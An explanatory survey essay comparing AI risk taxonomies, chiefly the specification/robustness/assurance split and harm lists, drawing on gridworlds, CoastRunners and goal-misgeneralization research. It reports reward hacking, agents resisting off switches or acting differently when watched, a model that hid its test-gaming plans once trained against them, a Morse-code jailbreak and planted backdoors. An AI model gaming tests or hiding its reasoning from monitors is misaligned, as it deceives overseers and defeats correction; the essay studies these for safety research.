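# Taxonomies of AI risk: specification, robustness and assurance compared with lists of harms

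## What a taxonomy of AI risk is and how taxonomies differ

A taxonomy of AI risk sorts the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do damage into named categories, such as "discrimination" or "misuse". Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74, all but five published after 2020, and extracted 1,725 entries from them.

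Taxonomies of AI risk vary greatly in size. In 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind divided technical AI safety into three parts. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that another scheme, AIR 2024, has 314 entries taken from regulations and corporate policies. The two schemes also sort different things, since DeepMind's researchers were classifying engineering problems and AIR 2024 covers things that governments and companies have written rules about. It therefore helps to ask what each taxonomy sorts, and for whom, before asking which is better.

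### What people use taxonomies for

Some taxonomies are used to plan research, and adding a category to one is largely a way to request money and people for that work. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out the safety problems that they think scientists should tackle first, with input from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. They sort research by the stage at which it helps: assessing risk, building the system, controlling it after release, and preparing society for the failures that get through. The 2025 edition had only the first three. They added the fourth, societal resilience, because they took the continued growth in incidents of misuse and malfunction as a sign that prevention alone was not enough.

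Auditors need a more exact taxonomy because they have to run tests based on it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work at the auditing firm Eticas, follow one entry, the leaking of personal information, from its name to a grade. The tester puts an email address into the text the model is working from and counts how often the model reveals it. GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model from OpenAI, never did so when the tester simply asked. When the prompt included one example of the model disclosing an address, the rate was 51%, and with three examples it was 84%. The auditors convert each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 (here 1, 4 and 5) and use the worst one to set the grade, in this case E on a scale from A to E. An average would have hidden the main finding, that the leak rate rises sharply after a single example. Because the rates come from a published benchmark rather than a live audit, and the model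 is long out of date, the exercise is poor evidence of how often current models leak personal information, though it is good evidence that the procedure works.

People who keep databases of AI incidents need labels to group and count similar incidents. Many general taxonomies grew out of that need, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). But many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A category may therefore look large because its incidents attract attention, even if they aren't especially frequent or severe.

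Lawmakers use categories to assign duties. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to address accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other things. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that such rules give little guidance on how to turn "accuracy" into something a tester can measure. That is a fair complaint from an auditor, but a legislature that wrote the measurements into the statute would probably have to amend it with every new kind of model.

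### Hazard, harm and risk

A puddle on a shop floor is a hazard, which means a source of possible harm. If a customer slips on it and breaks a wrist, the broken wrist is the harm. The risk depends on how likely somebody is to slip and how bad the fall would be. The same puddle in a locked storeroom is still a hazard, but the risk is much smaller.

Engineers have written these distinctions into standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the safety engineer's definition of a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product-safety standards. The guide defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

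Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example in which the hazard is a language model that writes biased text, to the disadvantage of some groups. The harm could be discrimination, or incitement that ends with several people injured. To turn this into a statement of risk, Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. These ratings are illustrative and don't come from measuring a model, but they show that a full statement of risk must include both severity and likelihood. A category name such as "bias" gives neither, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their own database leaves out both. Strictly speaking, many "risk" taxonomies are lists of hazards and harms, and readers can't judge how much to worry about an entry from its inclusion alone.

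Writers on AI do not keep to these meanings. Khlaaf objects that they often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although "threat" comes from computer security. *AI Risk*, a survey of how scholars understand the concept, excludes works that list AI risks without discussing what a risk is, because including them would have required guessing what the writers meant.

Careful sources also define hazard and risk differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as an event or activity. Ziosi and colleagues follow the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines it as a property, condition or state, such as high voltage. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management for organisations, defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects.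 Ziosi and colleagues borrow the structure of ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for content because it is about harm.

The term "systemic risk" is even more ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that come from society's wide use of AI, such as disruption to the labour market. The AI Act uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Two taxonomies could therefore each have a "systemic risk" category that contains quite different risks.

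What counts as a hazard in an AI system is also not obvious. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises the question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in itself, or only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a program that takes inputs and produces outputs. A system is one or more models plus the other parts that make them a usable application. A chatbot, for instance, is a language model with a chat window and perhaps a filter that blocks certain content.

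The difference matters for sorting because some hazards are in the model and others appear only once somebody has built a system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list three ways personal data can leak. A model can repeat something it memorised in training, it can disclose something a user has just entered, or one customer's data can reach another customer of the same service. A test of the model alone would probably miss the last of these, and the Eticas auditors have recorded it but not yet designed a test for it.

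Ziosi and colleagues see a similar gap in the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. Many focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and cover where and how people will run it less systematically.

### Organising principle

The organising principle of a taxonomy is the question used to decide where each item goes. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, call it the "meta-characteristic" and recommend deriving it from the taxonomy's purpose. Their example is computers, which can be validly sorted in more than one way. Someone sorting them by processing power will look at processors and memory, while someone sorting them by how people use them will look at the user interface and at how many applications can run at once.

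Bengio and colleagues sorted their research priorities first by stage and then, for policymakers, under seven headings such as cyber misuse and child safety. Research on the safety of openly downloadable models fills a single subsection in the first arrangement but appears under four of the seven headings in the second.

Three questions recur in taxonomies of AI risk: what failed in the system, what harm results, and who or what caused it. Suppose a stranger gets a company's chatbot to reveal a customer's email address by giving it made-up examples of such disclosures. Classifying the case by each question puts it in a different category.

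| Organising principle | Example category | Why the case belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| What failed in the system? | Robustness | The chatbot did not stay within safe limits under deliberate attack |
| What harm results? | Loss of privacy | A stranger now has the customer's address |
| Who or what caused it? | Misuse | A person extracted the address on purpose |

A category name can mislead a reader who does not know which question its authors had in mind. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which some authors use to mean a model leaking sensitive information from its training data and others use to mean freedom from government surveillance.

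These two privacy risks have little in common beyond the name. The leak is a defect that can occur without anyone intending it, and engineers can reduce it by cleaning the training data or testing what the model reveals. A state that uses AI to watch its citizens may have a system that works as intended, and a more reliable model would, if anything, make the surveillance more effective. The remedies for surveillance are legal and political. A regulator who compared two taxonomies only by their headings could find "privacy" in both and wrongly conclude that they covered the same risks.

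### Granularity

Granularity is how finely a taxonomy divides its subject. Even "privacy" in the narrower sense of leaked data can be divided further. Galdon Clavell and colleagues set separate thresholds for personal data that a model memorised and data that a user disclosed in the conversation. A model gets the worst severity score if it reveals memorised data in 30% of trials or disclosed data in 60%. They set the second threshold higher because users have some awareness of the exposure when they disclose the data themselves, and none when the model has memorised it.

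An auditor whose taxonomy had only a single entry called "data leakage" would lose that distinction. A minister drafting a bill doesn't need it, and the full Eticas scheme, with 70 subcategories in 10 categories, would hinder the minister more than help.

### What makes a classification good

Nickerson and colleagues formally define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, where every object takes exactly one value on each dimension. The values on a dimension therefore can't overlap or leave any object out. In practice, a taxonomy is usually also expected to have a stated rule for sorting objects and a way to revise the scheme when something new turns up.

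The four are compatible in principle but conflict in practice. The obvious way to fill a gap is to add a category, but new categories tend to overlap with old ones. For example, disinformation that someone produces with AI fits under both "misinformation" and "malicious use". Slattery and colleagues found that many taxonomies allow such overlaps in order to cover more risks, while others are short and omit some. Overlaps are especially likely when one list mixes causes, failures and harms, and whether a list should do so is disputed.

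An "other" category also lets a taxonomy cover every case, but it leaves the entries put there largely unclassified. Slattery and colleagues put 30% of their entries in "other" when they sorted them by whether the outcome was intentional.

Making a taxonomy shorter can also make it less precise. Nickerson and colleagues want a taxonomy short enough for people to hold in mind but with enough divisions to tell its objects apart, and they concede that these aims can conflict. Combinations multiply quickly, since three questions with three answers each make 27, and a fourth such question makes 81.

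Revising a taxonomy creates a different problem, because when a category changes meaning, new results can't be compared with older ones. The Eticas auditors widened and renamed their taxonomy's entry on personal information between versions 2 and 3. They now tie each audit to the version in force at the time, and the old name redirects to the new one. However, Slattery and colleagues found that few taxonomies describe an explicit revision process.

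Not all taxonomies state their rules, either. Nickerson and colleagues read 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, and in 30 of them they could not find the method used. Their survey stops at 2009 and is not about AI, so it shows only that leaving out the method is an older practice than the current AI taxonomies.

Gaps are the hardest fault to check for in a taxonomy, because someone first has to think of the missing item. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) looked for gaps by comparing its own 15 categories of risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) in the workplace with ten established risk classifications. Two categories, operational failures and strategic failures, had no full match in any of the ten.

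That is a real gap for an employer about to bring in such agents. It is less clearly a fault in the older lists, which were not written for employers. This kind of comparison also cannot show that the new list is complete, because it can only be used to find items that are already on that list. Ziosi and colleagues cite a related warning from the researchers Koessler and Schuett, who recommend taxonomies for reducing blind spots but caution that, without empirical data, a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness.

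## Specification, robustness and assurance: sorting by what goes wrong in the system

Engineers who build AI systems tend to sort risks by what failed, because that is the part they can repair. The best-known taxonomy of this kind, which DeepMind researchers published in 2018, divides risks into specification, robustness and assurance. Its ideas come largely from work on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them and gradually learns to act in ways that increase its reward.

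### Accidents and the design process

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts AI accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents in the mid-2010s was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought such scenarios invited needless speculation, and looked for safety problems that researchers could start experiments on at once.

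Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, and a system that maximises it would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In other cases the designer can recognise good behaviour but it isn't practical to check for it often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. Other accidents happen when the objective is right but the system learns badly, for instance because the training data were poor.

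Amodei and colleagues drew five research problems from this and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to the mess (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Both problems come from a wrong objective. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and the staff can't answer a question about every object on the floor (scalable oversight). While learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Techniques it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory, where conditions are unlike those it trained on (distributional shift).

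### A hidden score for what the designers want

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) turns several of these problems into small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each world has two scoring functions. The agent receives the reward function R as it learns. It never sees the performance function R*, which gives the score the designers would award if they could put everything they want into numbers.

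Comparing R with R* distinguishes specification problems from robustness problems. If the two differ, the problem is one of specification, because an agent can collect plenty of reward while doing something its designers don't want. If they are the same and the agent still does badly, the problem is one of robustness, because some feature of the world, such as a changed layout or an opponent, stops the agent from earning the reward.

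In one of the specification worlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the puzzle, gives the scores for both routes. The direct route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and earns R = 45. A detour pushes the box sideways, where the agent could still move it back, and earns R = 43. The designers want the box to stay movable, so R* subtracts 10 points for pushing it into the corner. This reduces the direct route's score to 35 and leaves the detour's at 43. An agent that maximises R takes the direct route. It has learned correctly, but R is faulty because it has no term for the box.

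In one of the robustness worlds, the agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on one layout and then moved the bridge by one cell. In the new layout, A2C scored −78.5 on average and Rainbow scored −72.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Rewriting the reward would not have helped, because R and R* are identical in this world, so the reward already described what the designers wanted.

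Leike and colleagues built worlds for eight problems, four of specification and four of robustness. The other specification problems were reward gaming, accepting interruption by an off switch, and behaving the same whether or not a supervisor is watching. The other robustness problems were coping with adversaries, exploring safely, and coping with actions that change the agent's own program. In the world for this last problem, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which it moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach the gold.

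Outside a gridworld, R and R* will nearly always differ, because practical objectives usually leave something out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a difference between the stated human objective and the specified one does not by itself establish a serious defect. For example, if R already included the penalty for the corner in the box puzzle, halving every reward would make R differ from R*, but the agent would still take the detour. The difference matters when it changes which behaviour scores best, or leaves the agent indifferent between outcomes that people care about.

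### The boat that went in circles

The standard example of a specification failure is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). Most human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

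The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

Here R is the game score and R* is finishing the race well. They differ, so this is a specification failure. The agent was competent, since it outperformed people at the game its reward described, and a more capable learner would probably have found the lagoon sooner.

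Leike and colleagues built a small version in which the agent earns 3 points each time it moves clockwise onto an arrow tile. An agent that steps on and off the same tile earns 3 points every second step, or 150 points over a 100-step episode. After the usual deduction of 1 point per step, its total is 50, the same as it would get for sailing around the track. R* counts laps, and an agent that steps back and forth completes none. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to step back and forth.

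Leike and colleagues defend grading an agent on a score it cannot see, which may seem unfair, because designers will make mistakes in their rewards and they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective, not the letter. They also argue that training encourages robustness, since a more robust agent usually earns more reward, but gives the agent no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They take this to suggest that specification problems deserve higher priority than robustness problems.

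The asymmetry is real, but I would not rely on it heavily, because the quality of the training conditions limits the push towards robustness.

 The lava agents never met the moved bridge in training, so nothing pushed them to cope with it.

### The third class

Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, formal verification and scalable oversight, explaining that these were harder to build as gridworlds, not less important. A year later, Pedro Ortega, one of the gridworlds researchers, and Vishal Maini published a classification that had a category for much of this work. It appeared in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog and divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, Vika's *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), quotes them as expecting later posts to fit broadly within the framework and their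 own views to change. They claimed only that the three areas were broad enough to be useful.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later organised a series of briefs around the same classes and defined each one. Specification means that a system behaves as its designer intended. Robustness means that it stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand it.

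*DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems*, a press account in Analytics India Magazine, adds that assurance has two parts. Monitoring means inspecting a system to analyse and predict its behaviour, and includes interpretability research, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable. Enforcement means controlling and restricting the system, and includes the ability to interrupt it. On robustness, the article reports a distinction between preventing failures and recovering from them, for instance by letting performance decline gradually instead of collapsing.

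| Class | Typical problems | Methods that researchers try |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Side effects, reward gaming | Learning the objective from human demonstrations or feedback |
| Robustness | Distributional shift, adversarial inputs, unsafe exploration | More varied training, cautious strategies, recovery after errors |
| Assurance | Operators can't tell what a system will do, or can't stop it | Interpretability tools, monitoring, means of interruption |

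### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Ortega and Maini also divided specification into three levels. The ideal specification (the "wishes") is what the designers have in mind. The design specification (the "blueprint") is what they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification (the "behaviour") is the objective that best describes what the finished system does. According to Analytics India Magazine, the post used the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and came to regret it.

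For the boat, the ideal specification was to finish the race, the design specification was the game score, and the revealed specification was to circle the lagoon for points. The gap was between the ideal and design specifications. The boat's behaviour closely matched the design specification, because circling earned a high score.

R* corresponds roughly to the ideal specification and R to the design specification. The revealed specification has no counterpart in the gridworlds comparison. It allows for another kind of gap, where the design specification is right but the system acts on a different objective.

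### Why sort by failure

The main argument for the three-way split is that each class has its own research methods. OpenAI's suggestions for the boat all change the objective. They were to let the agent imitate human players, have people rate its behaviour, or train it on many similar games so that it might learn a common-sense idea of what a race is for. For the lava world, Leike and colleagues keep the objective unchanged and suggest an agent that senses the lava and reacts, or one that keeps as far from it as possible in case something moves.

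Misclassifying a failure can lead to a fix that makes it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, a model of how the world works and a model of which outcomes are good. If the agent blunders in new situations, a better model of the world will probably help. If its model of good outcomes is systematically biased, the same improvement could make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

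A second argument for the classes is that they apply to any learning system, whatever harm follows. The boat hurt nobody, so it has no obvious place in a list of harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, sorts incidents into seven domains, most of which concern harms or misuse. It files the boat under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". An engineer can still learn from the case, because a system that ran a warehouse could have the same kind of flaw in its score.

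There is decent evidence for this generality. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied the five problems of Amodei and colleagues to programs that improve by variation and selection. The problems were relevant there too, although side effects often could not arise in existing experiments because the simulated robots had nothing important to damage. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of the gridworlds and kept the comparison of R with R*. Nearly all the models' moves were valid, so difficulty using the controls can't explain their mistakes.

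Language models also provide clear examples of both classes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which is a robustness failure. It also describes a model that wrote "let's hack" while finding ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. This is the same kind of specification failure as the boat's, with test results in place of targets. When the developer trained the model not to make such plans, it learned to obscure them. This attempt to fix the specification weakened assurance, because the plans were a large part of what people could monitor. The three classes are useful for choosing methods, but a research team can't work on each one in isolation.

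### A wrong goal from a correct reward

The boundary between specification and robustness is less clear than the boat example suggests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. An expert bot that knew the order was often present during training, and the agent learned to follow it.

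The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It moved skilfully around the obstacles but scored far worse than an agent acting at random. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but it pursues the wrong goal there.

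This is a robustness failure under the gridworlds comparison, because the reward was correct (R and R* were the same) and the trouble started when conditions changed. It is a specification failure under the three levels of specification, because it falls between the blueprint and the behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe it both ways in the same paper, first calling it a specific form of robustness failure and later placing it in the gap between the design and revealed objectives.

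The second test can also cover all robustness failures, because the gap between design and behaviour, read strictly, includes every case where a system fails to do what its reward describes. When the researchers flipped the spheres agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That looks like an ordinary robustness failure, but it is also a gap between design and behaviour. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by reserving "goal misgeneralization" for systems that remain capable of the intended task but competently pursue something else.

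The remedies don't settle how to classify goal misgeneralization either. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. More varied training is a robustness method, and here it worked. But a tester who looks only for incompetent behaviour could easily miss an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. It seems best to record goal misgeneralization as a robustness failure with its own label, because it can do more damage than an agent getting stuck.

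How a failure is classified also depends on how much of the design counts as the specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which uses Ortega and Maini's levels, includes the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. On that reading, the designers of the spheres agent made a specification mistake after all, because they never trained it with a bot that was wrong.

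It can be hard to tell which failure occurred in a real model. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps it had learned from harmless questions that it should always be informative, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favoured the advice, which would be a fault in the specification. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. Settling it would require the training records, because the model's output is the same in both cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalises badly.

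The boundary between assurance and the other categories is also unclear. In the 2017 gridworlds, accepting an off switch was a specification problem because the reward encouraged the agent to disable the switch. The 2018 split puts interruption under enforcement, which is part of assurance. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* sets R equal to R* in its version of the off-switch gridworld, which would make it a robustness problem under the original rule. It also subtracts the whisky bonus from R*, which turns a robustness problem into a specification problem. Researchers can reasonably define R* differently, so comparing it with R gives a clear classification only after someone has chosen a definition.

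### Misuse and effects on society

A larger complaint is that the three-way split has no place for people who use AI to do harm. If a fraudster downloads a model and has it write convincing emails to pensioners, the model may have no defect. It may follow instructions, cope with unusual requests and behave predictably. If the developer trained the model to refuse and the fraudster got around that training, one can call it a failure of robustness, but that describes only the developer's side of the fraud. Job losses and the concentration of power fit even less well, because they may result from systems that work as their builders intended.

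Defenders can reply that a taxonomy of technical failures isn't faulty for omitting fraud, because nobody promised to cover it. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set it aside to write about accidents. CSET says in its overview that training operators and fitting AI into existing networks deserve substantial attention but are outside its subject.

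This reply works as long as people remember the limits of the three classes. It is weaker when a company or a government uses "AI safety" to mean the whole problem and assumes the three classes cover it. In 2025, DeepMind researchers themselves divided the risks into four categories, with separate ones for misuse and structural risks.

A more basic difficulty is that R* stands for what the designers want, and other people may want something else. If a designer knowingly accepts harm to outsiders, R and R* can match perfectly, and the system can cause that harm without a specification or robustness failure.

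### Failures in deployed systems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) make the most detailed case against sorting risks this way. They took three of the five problems from 2016, found real cases that seemed to fit each one, and asked whether the technical description explained what had gone wrong.

They chose two fatal crashes to illustrate safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator, who should have intervened, had been looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior during trips but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

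The other crash killed the driver of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, so it did not brake or give a warning. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, which is what researchers on interruptibility ask for, but was not ready to. The Board listed overreliance on automation as one of the causes, and found that checking the driver's interaction with the steering wheel was a poor way to keep the driver engaged.

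Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed private viewing records and led to a lawsuit. They argue that "side effect" is misleading when the party in control gains from the harm and other people bear it. They also include harms that happen before a model produces any output, such as poorly paid workers labelling disturbing images, or the collection of millions of faces to train facial recognition.

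Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and published studies. In 2018 a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancers with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. The program closed without winning doctors' confidence.

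Raji and Dobbe conclude that these failures came mostly from interactions between people, organisations and machines. They want researchers to study mistakes in everyday engineering, test their categories against real cases, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe. Dobbe returned to the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

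Raji and Dobbe's strongest cases are the crashes, because the official investigators reached similar conclusions. But the technical description also fits the crashes. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk has a robustness problem, and the woman in Tempe would probably have lived if the software had been better. Raji and Dobbe answer that the companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public and expected them to fail, so safety depended on the people around the software. Both accounts can be true, since the technical one identifies what to repair and the organisational one explains why the car was on the road with so little protection.

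Their criticism applies somewhat less to the 2018 split than to the 2016 list, which had no class for assurance. But Ortega and Maini use "monitoring" to mean people inspecting the machine, and the problem at Uber and Tesla was that nobody made sure the people were paying attention. Four hand-picked cases can't show how common such failures are, but they do show that a complete account of an accident may need categories the split lacks.

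### Four classes instead of three

One response is to add a fourth class, as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) does. It divides research on machine learning safety into four areas, three of which roughly match specification, robustness and assurance.

| Split of 2018 | Nearest area in Hendrycks and colleagues | What it covers there |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Alignment | Building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify |
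| Robustness | Robustness | Withstanding adversaries and rare, extreme events |
| Assurance | Monitoring | Detecting malicious use, checking predictions, finding hidden functions |
| None | Systemic safety | Using machine learning against wider risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks |

Hendrycks and colleagues address misuse mainly under monitoring. They want detectors that identify unusual uses of a model, alert a human and trigger a safe fallback. They expect this to be difficult because a determined attacker will try to look normal, perhaps with help from another model. Monitoring also includes making a model's stated confidence accurate. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Operators who know that the stated confidence is accurate can judge when to override the model.

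A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a model. For example, a facial recognition system might admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Hendrycks and colleagues put backdoors under monitoring because the difficulty is finding them, though a reader of the 2018 split might file them under robustness because they involve an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues do put competent errors under robustness. Their example is a digital assistant that can book flights but picks the wrong destination. Such errors are close to goal misgeneralization, and putting them under robustness agrees with the gridworlds comparison.

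*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) rightly describes this scheme as taking a wider view of safety than the 2016 list, but the scheme's fourth area is still a programme of technical research. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, as a product of competition and pressure on inspectors. They use the case to argue for starting safety research early, but they don't give commercial pressure its own category. Raji and Dobbe's complaint about the original five problems would largely apply to these four areas too.

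### What later work has kept

Specification has lasted best. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* borrowed it for a different audience in 2022.

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* proposes that organisations following the main US framework for managing AI risk could treat specification as a set of practices under the framework's heading of safety. It cites the DeepMind post for the idea and recommends asking what perverse behaviour a system might produce if it fully optimised its objective.

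The 2025 Singapore Consensus, which covers only technical research, came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. For the stage of building a system, it follows an older sequence from safety engineering, which is to specify what the system should do, build it, and verify that it does so. It also distinguishes validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society, from verification, which checks whether the system meets the specification. The CoastRunners agent would pass verification against its score but fail validation.

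Specification is also broader in the Consensus than it was in 2018. It now includes settings where people disagree about what a system should do. The Consensus calls this disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, though voting and similar procedures can manage it. This broader definition partly meets Raji and Dobbe's demand to consider people other than the designers, and it gives up the convenient assumption of a single R* that everyone accepts.

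Robustness keeps its meaning but is no longer a main division. The Consensus defines it as continuing to behave as intended in a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks, and places work on it under both building and verification. Assurance changes more, and a reader who assumes its 2018 meaning will misread the Consensus. The term now means the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which requires specification, validation, design, implementation and verification. Monitoring and intervention after release have moved to a separate stage, control.

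The paper acknowledges these shifts. It notes that researchers use many definitions that don't match, and it does not claim that its own are better. It also acknowledges that its divisions overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to building a system or to controlling it, depending on whether the filter counts as part of the system.

The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues keeps specification, design and verification in the same order. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, several of which fit the 2018 categories. Adversarial resilience is a form of robustness, and auditability, legibility, interruptibility and runtime assurance would have fitted under monitoring or enforcement. Other principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making its identity traceable, come from ordinary computer security.

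Recent surveys of agents use the old classes unevenly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats specification and robustness as part of the "classical" view of safety, alongside scalable oversight and safe exploration. It adds that robustness is often necessary for safety but never sufficient.

An agent that deletes the wrong files under all conditions is still robust. A well-specified agent can fail when a tool breaks or its information is noisy.

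*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 38 studies on keeping agents' plans safe by stage (specification, verification or enforcement), and then by whether the check happens before, during or after the agent's actions. Verification and enforcement cover much of what Ortega and Maini called assurance. Robustness is not a separate stage in this scheme, and it has also had little attention in testing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found no safety benchmark for agents that makes robustness its main subject.

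## Lists of harms, from language models to one list for all AI

A harm list begins with the effects on people and covers the machine afterwards. One of the most influential, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), also comes from DeepMind and appeared four years after the three-way split. It covers only large language models. Later researchers made similar lists for all algorithmic systems, then compiled them from company and government rules, and finally from other people's lists.

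### Six areas of risk from language models

Weidinger and colleagues began with workshops at DeepMind, where researchers from several disciplines tried to foresee what could go wrong. They then searched the literature, from computer science to gender studies, for risks the workshops had missed. They identified 21 risks and grouped them into six areas.

| Area | How the harm comes about | Example |
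|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model faithfully reproduces unjust or abusive language in its training text | GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
| Information hazards | The model leaks sensitive information or infers it correctly | GPT-2 gave out phone numbers and email addresses without any malicious prompting |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives false, misleading or poor information | A chatbot built on GPT-3 told testers that a fictitious patient should kill themselves |
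| Malicious uses | A person uses the model to do harm on purpose | A college student used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Talking to a human-like system misleads users or lowers their guard | Users tell a chatbot private things they would otherwise keep to themselves |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Widely used applications help some groups and hurt others | A model imitates an artist's style closely enough to take the artist's income |

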